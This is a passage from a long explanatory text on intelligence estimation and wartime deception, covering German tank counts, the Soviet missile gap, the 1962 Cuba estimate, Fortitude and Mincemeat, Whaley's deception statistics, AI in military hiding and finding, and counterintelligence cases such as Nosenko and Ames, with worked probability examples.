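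The method failed when the markings did not represent what the analysts wanted to count. The analysts underestimated assault gun production by 71 percent in 1942 because collectors in the field had neglected these guns. They also estimated from parts that Germany made 18,000 V-1 flying bombs in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably kept the number of finished bombs below 6,000.

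The Germans made only a half-hearted effort at concealment. After 1940, tank makers replaced their names with codes, but Krupp's Magdeburg plant just filed its name off the old plates and stamped the code on them. Issuing serial numbers in random order from a much larger range would have defeated the formula, though it would have made spare parts harder to manage.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American analysts tried to count Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) without any captured missiles to examine. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA predicted in 1960 that the Soviet Union would have 150 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy predicted 50, and the Air Force predicted 200. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor.

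In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with the correction.

The earlier forecasts were wrong partly because they depended on what Soviet leaders would decide to deploy as well as on what they could build. The agencies concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the belief that the force was large.

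Some analysts had made more accurate estimates with the evidence available at the time. In April 1960 a small American working group reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam, while the official estimate projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-year. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence as the Americans, also estimated the ICBM force more accurately. But they did poorly on medium-range missiles for most of the period, so their success with ICBMs may not reflect better reasoning in general. The American estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers changed little after the new evidence of 1961.

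Even then the agencies disagreed. The head of Air Force intelligence still believed the Soviet Union had about 50 ICBM launchers, because the missile had been available early and had performed well in tests. That was good evidence that the Soviet Union could have deployed more missiles, but much weaker evidence that it had chosen to.

### The Cuba estimate

The next year the agencies had to predict a Soviet choice more directly. In CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate dated September 19, they judged that Moscow was sending arms mainly to protect Castro's government from an American attack. They recognized that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but considered such a deployment "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On October 14 an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

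In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) defended his board's work. The CIA's inspector general had searched more than a thousand reports from the six months before the discovery and found eight that might have referred to strategic missiles. Kent thought that two or three of these should have caused alarm, but none of those had arrived by September 19. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown ground observers to be wrong.

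Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from Soviet caution in earlier crises and from American anger about Castro. Kent argued that the analysts, unlike Khrushchev, had judged the American reaction correctly. He thought no method could reveal when an opponent was about to make a dramatic mistake.

The first part of this defense is strong, since the analysts could not have used reports they did not have. The second is weaker because the analysts, like the French in 2022, relied on their own idea of a sensible choice when they needed to judge how Khrushchev expected Washington to react.

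Smith (2007) makes a similar criticism in *The Perils of Analysis*. He finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone tested the assumption that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were. Khrushchev expected that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational, a possibility the analysts apparently did not consider.

An example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose Soviet leaders would send missiles 2 percent of the time if they expected an American military response, and half the time if they expected to get away with it. An analyst who is 90 percent sure that they expect a response should put the chance of missiles at

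0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or about 7 percent.

If the analyst is only 60 percent sure, the chance of missiles rises to about 21 percent. They would still be unlikely, but the case for more reconnaissance flights would be much stronger.

The analysts seem to have been right about the motive. Smith, drawing on later historical work, says that Khrushchev's main concern was an American invasion of Cuba. But Kent conceded that his board had not gone on to argue that Moscow might send missiles to deter an invasion.

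John McCone, the director of the CIA, had said since August that he expected missiles. In a message filed as CIA's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, he suggested that the Soviets might take an unexpected risk because a base in Cuba would strengthen their bargaining position elsewhere. His one correct dissent is weak evidence of better judgment without a record of his other warnings. Kent also warned that analysts who always predict the worst will lose their audience. Smith replies that officials now ask to hear about unlikely but dangerous possibilities, which an analyst can describe without predicting them.

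### Why intentions are harder to estimate

Thousands of tanks, each with dozens of marked parts, gave the statisticians many observations, so errors in a few mattered little. A decision to send missiles may leave only a few conversations and orders as evidence. By the time a camera can see signs of the decision, such as a cleared launch site, the government is already carrying it out.

Intentions can also change quickly or not yet exist. Kent compared the problem to asking people about next year's holiday, since they may have no plan yet or may give a different answer a year later. In the 1961 missile estimate, the agencies thought there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how large a missile force they wanted by 1966, which would have made the number a mystery in Nye's sense.

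### What leaders and intelligence services look at

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how governments judge intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She looked at which evidence leaders and intelligence services cited, and checked whether their views changed when that evidence did.

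Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain relied on his own meetings with Hitler and his ambassador's reports from Berlin, and he remained hopeful until Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. The invasion affected him strongly, partly because Hitler had broken promises made to him personally. Reagan's private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev likewise helped convince him that Soviet intentions had changed.

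Intelligence services paid more attention to weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. They tended to infer from such estimates when Germany might fight. Britain and Germany were at war by September 1939. The estimate of readiness may have been reasonable, but Hitler did not wait until his forces met the British standard.

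American estimates of the Soviet Union sometimes relied on circular reasoning. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future forces, then used those estimates as evidence of intentions. A more careful analyst could have avoided this without any new intelligence.

Costly signals, which should in theory reveal more than words, did not settle arguments either. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his view that the Soviet Union was expansionist, despite Gorbachev's concessions. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, had been just as quick to read German actions as hostile from 1934 onward. Both men interpreted new evidence through their existing expectations, though Vansittart's suspicion now looks wise and Weinberger's excessive.

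Yarhi-Milo doesn't test whether her subjects judged their adversaries correctly, so her study can't show whether personal impressions or weapons counts are the better guide. Her evidence on the British services is also limited, because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the Chiefs of Staff rarely discussed intentions.

### Can great powers know one another's intentions?

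The political scientist Sebastian Rosato thinks the problem is deeper than a poor choice of evidence. He argues that a great power can almost never be confident that another's intentions are peaceful, because leaders have reasons to hide their intentions and may later change them. According to the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, great powers therefore feel compelled to build up their forces and alliances, which alarms their rivals in turn.

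Rosato's *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021) examines periods in which rivals supposedly trusted each other, including the Anglo-American rapprochement of 1895–1906 and the end of the Cold War. Rosato concludes that the rivals remained acutely uncertain and competed for security. But a government that is 90 percent sure of its neighbor's good intentions may still buy weapons in case it is wrong, so continued competition does not show acute uncertainty.

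In *Correspondence* (2015), Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen replied to the article in which Rosato had made his case. Glaser and Kydd had both helped develop the theory that costly actions can reveal intentions. Glaser had argued, for example, that an arms build-up can convince a rival that a state is more dangerous than the rival had thought.

Much of the disagreement depends on how much confidence a government needs. In "Against Optimism," a chapter of his book, Rosato considers the argument that several weak clues can together be a dependable guide. Whether this is true depends on what share of hostile states can fake all of the clues. Suppose one hostile state in five can imitate a peaceful one perfectly. However many reassuring clues an observer collects, they can then be at most five times as likely to come from a peaceful state as from a hostile one. An observer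 who starts from even odds can become at most 83 percent confident that the other state is peaceful. If imitating the clues would require such large sacrifices that only one hostile state in 50 would do it, the limit rises to 98 percent.

A probability of 83 percent is far from certain but can still be useful. By the same reasoning as the threshold rule for warnings, it justifies a conciliatory step if the harm from a mistake would be less than about five times the benefit of the step. Moving one division away from the border might meet that condition, but disbanding most of the army would not. Rosato's skepticism is therefore most persuasive for decisions in which one mistake could be fatal.

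His point about the future is harder to answer. Even if France had read the minds of Germany's leaders perfectly in 1925, it would not have known what Hitler would do in 1938, because he was not yet in power. An analyst could have estimated the chance that an aggressive government would replace them, but that would have been a forecast about German politics rather than the discovery of an existing intention.

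### What the documents can settle

Archives are most reliable on questions like how many tanks Germany built, though even production records contain errors. Ruggles and Brodie found that the ministry's V-1 statistics contradicted partial reports from the assembly plants. The ministry's figures for trucks were about 18 percent below the serial-number estimate, possibly because they covered only trucks for direct military use.

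Documents about intentions are harder to interpret because the people who wrote them were often trying to persuade someone. A minister may tell the cabinet that he wants war for security when he privately wants territory, and an official who opposes a leader may keep quiet in a meeting. A war plan may show only that the general staff was doing its job. An outsider who found the Jericho Wall plan in 2022 might have misread it as a decision to attack. In a government like Saddam's, which often left its most sensitive decisions unrecorded, the absence of a written order is weak evidence that no order was given.

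Historians can reduce these problems by comparing documents written for different readers. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Chamberlain told his cabinet, and his sister in a private letter, that he could no longer rely on Hitler's assurances. The agreement between the two accounts makes it more likely that he meant it. Such comparisons are easier for democracies. Yarhi-Milo studied only Western governments' assessments because the records available from nondemocratic states were too poor to show how their leaders judged other countries.

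Even when historians can find out what a leader intended, the analysts' evidence may remain secret. In the State Department's published text of the 1961 missile estimate, censors left the numbers intact but removed several lines from the passage on how much of the Soviet Union the agencies could observe. Readers of that version can compare the estimate of 10 to 25 launchers with later evidence, but they cannot fully judge whether it was the best conclusion from what the analysts had seen.

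## Wartime records of deception in Fortitude and Mincemeat

Historians have unusually full records of two Allied deceptions of the Second World War, including the plans, the false evidence and how the Germans interpreted it. Mincemeat helped disguise the invasion of Sicily in 1943, and Fortitude the invasion of France in 1944. In both, the Allies planted clues that would lead a sensible German analyst to a false conclusion.

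### The letters on the body

In the spring of 1943 Sicily was the obvious next target for the Allied armies in North Africa. According to the University of Plymouth, British intelligence dressed the body of Glyndwr Michael, a vagrant who had died from eating rat poison, as a Royal Marines officer called William Martin. At the end of April they put the body into the sea off Spain with confidential letters. Spain was neutral but friendly to Germany, and the British hoped that Spanish officials would pass the letters to the Germans. *Deathly Deception* (Smyth, 2010) describes how the British gave the dead man a private personality as well as a rank.

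The letters indicated that the Allies would land in Greece and make a smaller attack in the western Mediterranean, but did not explicitly identify Sardinia as the target of the smaller attack. Alexis von Roenne, a senior German army analyst, inferred that target in an assessment that the blog Far Outliers (2026) quotes from a book on the operation. One letter included a request for Martin's return once the attack was over. Von Roenne took this to mean a small, commando-style operation, which suited an island and was therefore "another point in favour of Sardinia".

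The letters also said that the Allies would pretend to threaten Sicily as a cover. This was probably the cleverest part of the forgery, because an analyst who believed it would expect to see preparations against Sicily whether or not the Allies meant to land there. Such preparations would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so seeing them would barely change the analyst's estimate of a landing in Sicily, even though they were true evidence of one.

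Hitler was already worried about the Balkans, which supplied German industry with copper, bauxite, chrome and oil. TimeGhost's *Operation Mincemeat (Deception for Operation Husky, invasion of Sicily) launched* explains that a wider deception, Operation Barclay, played on this fear. The Allies set up a headquarters in Cairo for an imaginary Twelfth Army of twelve divisions and held maneuvers in Syria with dummy tanks.

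German deployments fit the deception, but they don't prove that the deception caused them. According to Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969), the number of German divisions in the Balkans rose from 7 to 13 between May 7, 1943 and the landing in Sicily on July 10, while the number in Italy rose from 2 to 7. The Germans were reinforcing the true theater as well as the false one, and Hitler might have sent some of the six extra divisions to the Balkans anyway. By June 1944 there were 28 German divisions in the Balkans. Some had replaced Italian garrisons after Italy surrendered, and the Allies were still pretending to threaten the region, so the later figure doesn't separate the causes either.

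It is also uncertain whether von Roenne was fooled. He came to oppose Hitler and was executed after the plot of July 1944, and some historians suspect that he passed on reports he did not believe.

### An imaginary army opposite Calais

A year later most German commanders expected the main landing in the Pas-de-Calais, where the Channel is narrowest. English Heritage's *D-Day Deception* says that Fortitude South, the part of the plan concerned with France, aimed to reinforce this belief. (Fortitude North invented a threat to Norway.)

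Strengthening a belief is much easier than creating one. If an analyst already thinks there is a 70 percent chance of a landing at Calais, false evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that to 82 percent. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 42 to bring an analyst from 10 percent to the same point.

*Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) explains how the Allies built up the threat by inventing the First United States Army Group in southeast England and putting it under General George Patton, whom the Germans considered the most capable Allied commander. From April 24, 1944, a small team imitated the radio traffic of more than 150,000 men. The plan also called for dummy landing craft in the estuaries in case German aircraft flew reconnaissance there.

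The most useful channel was a group of supposed German spies, because by then MI5, the British security service, controlled every German agent in the country. The most trusted was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard code-named Garbo. The Germans believed he was running 27 sub-agents, all of whom were imaginary.

The Germans assembled their picture of Allied forces from details the agents supplied. In late April Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area, although one was in Wales and the other in Wiltshire. A few days later Brutus, a Polish officer also working for MI5, reported the same thing, and the Germans took this as confirmation. By May they had counted 79 divisions in Britain, but there were 52.

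The British could also watch the deception working. They were reading German messages, and the questionnaires the Germans sent their agents showed what the Germans believed and what worried them. Tavares calls this a closed loop, because the planners could revise any story the Germans doubted.

To maintain Garbo's reputation, the planners also let him warn the Germans of the Normandy landing a few hours beforehand, too late to be useful. The German station in Madrid was slow to handle the message and forwarded it only at 6:08 a.m., after the bombardment had begun, but Garbo still got credit for trying.

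### Garbo's message and the German response

The Allies now needed the Germans to think Normandy was a diversion. Just before midnight on June 8, Garbo began sending the message that historians often date to June 9. He said he had consulted his agents and concluded that the landing was "a diversionary maneuver designed to draw off enemy reserves". He added that, because strong forces remained in southeast England, the next attack would probably come in the Pas-de-Calais.

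Hitler had a copy by 10 p.m. on June 9. By 7:30 the next morning he had cancelled orders moving reserves to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. According to Tavares, four armored and mechanized divisions reached Normandy, while seven other divisions suitable for a counterattack stayed to defend the Pas-de-Calais.

The timing suggests that the message mattered, and FAS's *Fortitude South* adds that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited Garbo's reports in accounts of his meetings with the high command. But Josephine, a German agent in Stockholm whom the British did not control, had given the same warning. Another agent there predicted landings in Norway and Denmark within days.

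The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier doubts that either Garbo or Fortitude deserves so much credit. According to HistoryNet's summary of her book *D-Day Deception*, Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the German Fifteenth Army, which held the Pas-de-Calais, probably could not have reached Normandy in time whatever its orders. The Germans had also expected a landing at Calais from the start. These points limit how much effect the message could have had, but they don't rule one out. Hitler did change an order, but nobody can know how soon the division he stopped would have arrived or what it would have achieved.

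Not all the Germans were convinced, either. The Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* cites a German intelligence brief of June 5 that still expressed doubt about the invasion. But the Allies did not need the Germans to be certain. As in the two-target game described earlier, a German commander who thought a second landing unlikely could still have good reason to guard Calais.

### Three reports with one author

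Weapons and Warfare names Garbo, Brutus and a third agent, Tate, as the most important controlled agents. Garbo reported to the German station in Madrid, Brutus to the one in Paris and Tate to the one in Hamburg, which made them look independent.

Suppose a German analyst thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a second landing at Calais. An honest agent would report preparations 80 percent of the time if a landing were coming and 20 percent of the time if it were not. Each report of preparations has a likelihood ratio of 4, and three independent reports have a combined ratio of 4³ = 64. This turns odds of 1 to 3 into about 21 to 1, a probability of 96 percent.

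Now suppose the analyst allows a 10 percent chance that the British control all three agents. If they do, every agent will report preparations when no landing is coming, and none will when one is. The probability of three such reports is

- 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.461 if a second landing is coming
- 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 = 0.107 if it is not

The combined likelihood ratio is only about 4.3, so the analyst should put the chance of a second landing at 59 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of agents, assuming they all agree.

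| Agreeing reports | Chance of a second landing if the agents are surely independent | The same with a 10% chance of common control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 46% |
| 3 | 96% | 59% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 24% |

If the analyst considers that one party may control all the agents, the later reports add nothing to his confidence in what they claim and eventually reduce it. Ten honest agents would rarely all agree, so unanimity begins to suggest a single source, and after ten reports he is about as confident as he was before the first.

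A careful deceiver therefore includes some mistakes. When one of Garbo's reports proved false, he could blame a fictional sub-agent. If a sub-agent became a liability, MI5 could invent a fatal illness or an arrest for him.

Josephine is a harder problem for the analyst because the British did not control him. But he got his information from contacts in the Swedish armed forces, who may have picked up the same false story in London. If so, his reports were not independent evidence, even if he passed them on honestly.

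### Whaley's count of deceptions

Fortitude and Mincemeat are two famous successes, so they cannot show how often deception works. Whaley searched the histories of 16 wars between 1914 and 1968 for every case of strategic surprise or deception at the start of a war, campaign or major battle. He found 68, including one he found too late to include in most of his tables. He also collected 47 smaller, tactical examples.

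| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and surprise | 49 | 25 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |

Of the 56 strategic deceptions in the table, 49 (88 percent) coincided with surprise. Whaley concluded that the deceiver almost always succeeds, however sophisticated the victim is.

The way Whaley found his cases probably inflates his 88 percent success rate. About halfway through his research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise, so he was more likely to find deceptions that had worked. Failed ones leave less for historians to write about, especially if no battle followed. Operation Cockade, for example, threatened landings in western Europe in 1943, but the Germans moved divisions out of the region anyway. It is one of six Allied deceptions compared in Bacon's *Second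 World War Deception*, but it is not on Whaley's list. If he missed 40 such failures, the success rate would drop to 51 percent.

Whaley's data also can't show how much deception raises the chance of surprise, because that would require knowing how often attackers achieve surprise without it. He examined 53 further operations, but he chose them because they involved neither surprise nor deception, so they can't be used to estimate that rate.

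Random sampling avoids some of these problems. In *Military Deception in Focus*, Skeffington took a random sample of 40 historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53 percent of them, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80 percent. The small sample gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and the study measured how common deception was, not how often it worked.

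Some of Whaley's other findings concern surprise without deception. Of 162 operations, 44 percent began later than first planned, so an accurate early report of the date would have looked wrong. False alerts preceded 17 of 102 surprise operations but only 3 of 61 others. These numbers are small but consistent with the cry-wolf effect.

### Whether a cleverer target is safer

Experience in deceiving others evidently did not protect the British from being deceived. They were probably the most practised deceivers of the war, yet Whaley notes that a flimsy German deception campaign kept them expecting an invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it.

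Skill at interpretation can help the deceiver. A careless reader might have passed over the request for Major Martin's return, and it took a good analyst to treat it as evidence of the size of an attack and then of its location. Missing a false signal can also protect its target. Some of the false radio traffic for Fortitude North had no effect because the Germans had sent their listening units in Norway to Finland to work against the Russians.

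A better analyst would have had some ways to resist Fortitude. He could have noticed that Garbo, Brutus and Tate all worked in a country where one security service might have caught all three. He could then have looked for evidence that MI5 did not control, such as aerial photographs of the camps where Patton's men were supposed to be living, though these were hard to get because German aircraft seldom got through British defenses. He could also have grown more doubtful as the weeks passed and no second landing came. But the Germans awarded Garbo the Iron Cross on July 29, more than seven weeks after D-Day.

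Whaley also suggests that analysts map the dummy tanks they discover and ask what false plan the dummies would support. Analysts usually just remove the dummies from their count of real tanks. A cluster of dummy landing craft opposite Calais would suggest that the real attack was going elsewhere, unless the enemy meant the dummies to be found.

Suspecting the agents would not have been enough to reveal the deception, because an analyst who ignored their reports would have gone back to the original German view, which already favored Calais. To infer that Calais was not the target, he would have had to be fairly sure that the British were writing the reports. Whaley argues that even a crude deception forces a wary opponent either to spread his forces or to gamble on having guessed correctly.

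An AI analyst could check thousands of reports for shared origins, perhaps more thoroughly than any German officer. It would also find more hidden connections, including planted ones. If the deceiver had a copy of the same model, he could test many versions of a forged letter on it before sending one, whereas the British had to send theirs and wait for the German reaction.

### AI and the contest between hiding and finding

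Edward Geist, whose argument about computational complexity came up earlier, thinks AI will help the side that hides. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) start from generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. These networks are known for producing realistic pictures of people who do not exist. Geist and Blumenthal argue that armies could adapt them to imitate how important targets look to enemy sensors. They also imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that would choose where to put decoys, false radio traffic and real equipment.

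Their main reason is that the two sides have different data. An army can record its own forces in as much detail as it likes and use the data to train its fakes. Its opponent has to learn from incomplete and noisy observations, some of them planted. Software that detects fakes needs real examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil those by adding flaws typical of fakes to its genuine signals. The hider may also only need to confuse the enemy, not make it believe anything in particular. Some generated images look like an ordinary room at first glance but contain no recognizable object, and an army might try to make a battlefield similarly hard to interpret.

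A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) treats hiding versus finding as one of four military competitions that AI could reshape. Burdette (2026) writes in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* that the report advises the American military to look for ways of using AI that exploit deception, among other things. This adds less support than it seems to, because Geist is one of the report's seven authors.

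Others expect finders to win. Geist and Blumenthal cite an essay in Foreign Affairs that predicts there will be "nowhere to hide" once armies have quantum sensors. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, says deception has become harder because military and commercial sensors now guide large numbers of precision weapons. An NDU Press article (2026) argues that plentiful data and ever more powerful models have made superior analysis critical to military advantage.

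Both sides have a point. Suppose an army has 10 real missile launchers and 90 decoys, and the enemy has five kinds of sensor, each of which exposes a decoy 30 percent of the time. If the sensors fail independently, a decoy survives all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. About 15 decoys remain, so the share of real launchers among the enemy's possible targets rises from 10 percent to 40 percent. More sensors would rule out more decoys. But if the army designs its decoys to fool all five kinds of sensor together, a decoy that fools one may well fool the rest, and the extra sensors then give the enemy little new information.

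The hider has difficulties as well. It has to guess which sensors and software the enemy uses, and convincing decoys take money and labor that could go into real weapons. Geist and Blumenthal accept that this expense has often deterred commanders from using deception, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than none. Their argument is a forecast, and nobody can yet compare both sides' records of an AI deception campaign as historians have done for Fortitude.

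Armies are preparing for such campaigns anyway. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are learning to change how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to enemy systems. They also practise spotting when their own machines are wrong. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) notes that if a deception falsely convinces the enemy that troops are in an area where civilians live, the enemy may attack the civilians. The imaginary camps in Kent posed the same problem.

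## Counterintelligence records of double agents and mole hunts

Fortitude worked because the Germans trusted spies they should have doubted. An intelligence service can also make the opposite mistake and reject a spy or defector who is telling the truth. As with warnings of attack, a service that applies a stricter test catches more enemy plants but turns away more genuine sources. Counterintelligence, the work of protecting a service against enemy spies, has left detailed records of both mistakes.

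### How Britain ran Germany's spies

The best account of an intelligence service trusting its agents too much comes from the side that exploited that trust, in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972). Masterman, an Oxford historian, wrote it as a secret report for MI5 in 1945. He had chaired the Twenty Committee, which decided what MI5's controlled agents could tell Germany. MI5 says it turned 120 German agents during the war, although Masterman notes that many of the cases never developed.

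After France fell in 1940, travelers could enter Britain legally only through Sweden or Portugal, which made them easier to screen. Germany often gave a new spy the name of an existing agent to contact in an emergency, and that agent almost always worked for MI5 already. As long as these agents kept sending reports, Germany had little reason to build a second network. It also paid them about £85,000, which covered most of the cost of deceiving Germany.

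Any officer in the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, could recruit and run his own agents, and his prestige and probably his income depended on them. So when Berlin doubted an agent, the agent's handler defended him. The handler was also the person most likely to know the case well enough to spot a contradiction.

The Germans usually had a reasonable excuse for an agent's mistakes, too. If he reported preparations to invade Norway and no invasion came, he might have exaggerated, the Allies might have changed their plans, or the British might have fooled him with dummy landing craft. Any of these seemed more likely than years of treachery. MI5 once made deliberate, glaring blunders in running one agent so that the Germans would realize he was under British control and think the other agents genuine by comparison, but the Germans went on trusting him.

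Yet the Germans almost always ignored the promising recruits MI5 put in their way. They were most suspicious before hiring an agent and least suspicious afterwards, when they had far more evidence to judge him by.

This trust hurt Germany especially in the last year of the war, when it relied on agents to learn where its missiles were landing. The Germans could calculate when each V-2 rocket would arrive. The agents reported real explosions in central London, but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. The Germans would therefore mistake a rocket that fell short for a hit, and a hit for an overshoot. In the four weeks to February 17, 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, ending well outside London. A captured German map of two weeks of results, based on agents' reports, put the average near Charing Cross, in central London.

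The British were too suspicious themselves. For years they assumed that Germany had other spies in Britain who could check the controlled agents' reports, so they sent fewer lies than they could have. They had some grounds for this, because the Germans had told one agent to order late breakfasts at a London hotel and wait for a contact to approach him. Masterman concluded that excessive caution had wasted opportunities.

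### Cuba's double agents

In Cuba, the CIA repeated the Abwehr's mistake. In June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer posted to Czechoslovakia, drove across the border to Austria and defected. He told the CIA that nearly every agent it had recruited in Cuba since the early 1960s was working for Fidel Castro. According to a Zee News report on a book by the former CIA analyst Brian Latell, there were about four dozen of these double agents, and Castro ran them personally.

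A hostile service might want the CIA to believe such a claim, since the CIA would then abandon any genuine agents it had. But within weeks, Time reported, Cuban television was showing double agents who came forward to expose alleged American spies. The broadcasts ended those agents' usefulness, and people who had really been spying for the CIA were unlikely to have volunteered to appear. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reports that Cuba boasted of feeding the CIA false information for up to 20 years. American officials replied that the campaign was meant to endanger their diplomats and reduce the effect of a defection.

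As with Garbo, Brutus and Tate, comparing the Cuban agents' reports with one another would not have exposed the deception.

### Golitsyn and Nosenko

James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, had learned about the Double-Cross System as a young officer in wartime London. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, the CIA historian David Robarge (2009) says its success was one reason Angleton later believed in a grand Soviet deception. Robarge thinks Angleton had good reason to be suspicious at first. Between 1959 and 1963, operations failed and the Soviets caught agents, which made it clear that something was badly wrong in Western intelligence.

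In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, defected to the United States. He warned that the KGB had spies high in Western intelligence services and would send false defectors to discredit him. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, first contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected early in 1964, about two months after the assassination of President Kennedy. He said the KGB had no ties to Kennedy's assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, who had once lived in the Soviet Union. He also gave harmless explanations for some of Golitsyn's leads.

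By Golitsyn's account, Nosenko was just the sort of man the KGB would send. If Nosenko was genuine, Golitsyn had been wrong to warn about him, and perhaps wrong about much else. Nosenko had exaggerated his rank and contradicted himself, but a genuine defector anxious for asylum might do the same.

The CIA held Nosenko for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement, and interrogated him harshly, but he never confessed to being a plant. Popular accounts say that Angleton ordered this treatment. Robarge lists that claim among the stories about Angleton that are not completely true or provable.

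In 1968 a review by the CIA's security office concluded that Nosenko was genuine, and the agency later hired him as a consultant. A second internal study in 1976 also accepted him and attacked the theory behind his detention, which it called the "monster plot". His first case officer, Tennent Bagley, never agreed, and argued in his book *Spy Wars* that Nosenko's first approach was meant to protect Soviet spies already inside American intelligence. Critics point out that Bagley relied on unnamed former KGB officers for essential information.

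The theory affected much more than one prisoner. According to *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), Angleton became convinced that high-level Soviet spies in the CIA were helping the KGB run false agents against it. That cast doubt on the CIA's other Soviet sources as well. No one knows how many good sources it lost. The CIA study of the damage did not examine this in depth, for lack of time, and the people consulted for it disagreed.

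Robarge is clearer about other harm Angleton did. His staff put so much effort into looking for moles, enemy spies inside their service, that they did too little spying on the other side. He mishandled cases in Norway and Canada, although investigators there eventually found the real spies. The hunt did uncover one past spy in the CIA, code-named "Sasha", but Robarge thinks the hunt itself did much more damage than Sasha. Angleton also largely ignored other hostile services, including Cuba's, which was then filling the CIA's files with false agents. Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, eventually decided that Angleton was either a fraud or a KGB agent.

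### When every fact fits the plot

Anyone who believed in the plot could explain whatever Nosenko said. They could treat accurate information as facts the KGB was giving away to make him credible, and wrong information as lies he told on the KGB's orders.

Both explanations are possible, but accurate and inaccurate information cannot both be evidence that he was a plant. Suppose a plant would give accurate information 80 percent of the time and a genuine defector 60 percent. Starting from even odds, an accurate report raises the probability that he is a plant to 57 percent. On the same assumptions, a plant would give inaccurate information 20 percent of the time and a genuine defector 40 percent, so an inaccurate report must lower the probability to 33 percent. An analyst who thinks plants and genuine defectors are equally likely to be accurate must give both kinds of report a likelihood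 ratio of 1, and neither should change his belief.

Angleton's suspicion therefore had to rest on something other than the accuracy of Nosenko's reports, and it rested mostly on Golitsyn. Robarge notes that Angleton had no other source, human or technical, to guide the hunt. The British, by contrast, could read German messages to see whether Berlin believed their double agents.

A better test would have been whether Nosenko exposed anything the KGB would refuse to give away. Suppose a genuine defector with his access would expose a valuable, active spy half the time, while the KGB would let a plant do so only 5 percent of the time. If Nosenko exposed such a spy, a 90 percent probability that he was a plant would fall to 47 percent. But the value of what he exposed is hard to judge, since the KGB might hand over a spy it expected to lose anyway.

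### Ames and the bank deposits

In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, volunteered to spy for the KGB. According to the case study *Ames*, he compromised more than 100 operations and caused the execution of 10 Soviet officials who worked for the CIA. In *Aldrich Ames and Me*, his former colleague Thompson (2026) puts the deaths at about 15.

Ames's duties gave him a legitimate reason to meet Soviet officials, so the meetings alone proved little. In August 1992 investigators compared the meeting dates with his bank records and found that large deposits had followed the meetings.

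An invented example shows why this was such good evidence. Suppose a large deposit followed within days of each of three meetings. If an innocent officer had a 10 percent chance of making such a deposit after each meeting, the chance of three matches would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. If a paid spy had a 90 percent chance each time, it would be 0.9³, or about 73 percent. Three matches would therefore be 729 times as likely for a spy as for an innocent officer. If Ames was one of 200 equally likely suspects, the matches would raise the probability of his guilt from 0.5 percent to about 79 percent.

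That would justify close surveillance but not a conviction. It would be weaker evidence if nobody had narrowed the list of suspects first, because checking 20,000 innocent employees in the same way would turn up about 20 with three matches by chance.

The FBI began watching Ames closely in 1993. It searched his trash and home and found documents about his spying. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), agents arrested him outside his house on February 21, 1994. He pleaded guilty.

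### The wrong suspect at the wrong agency

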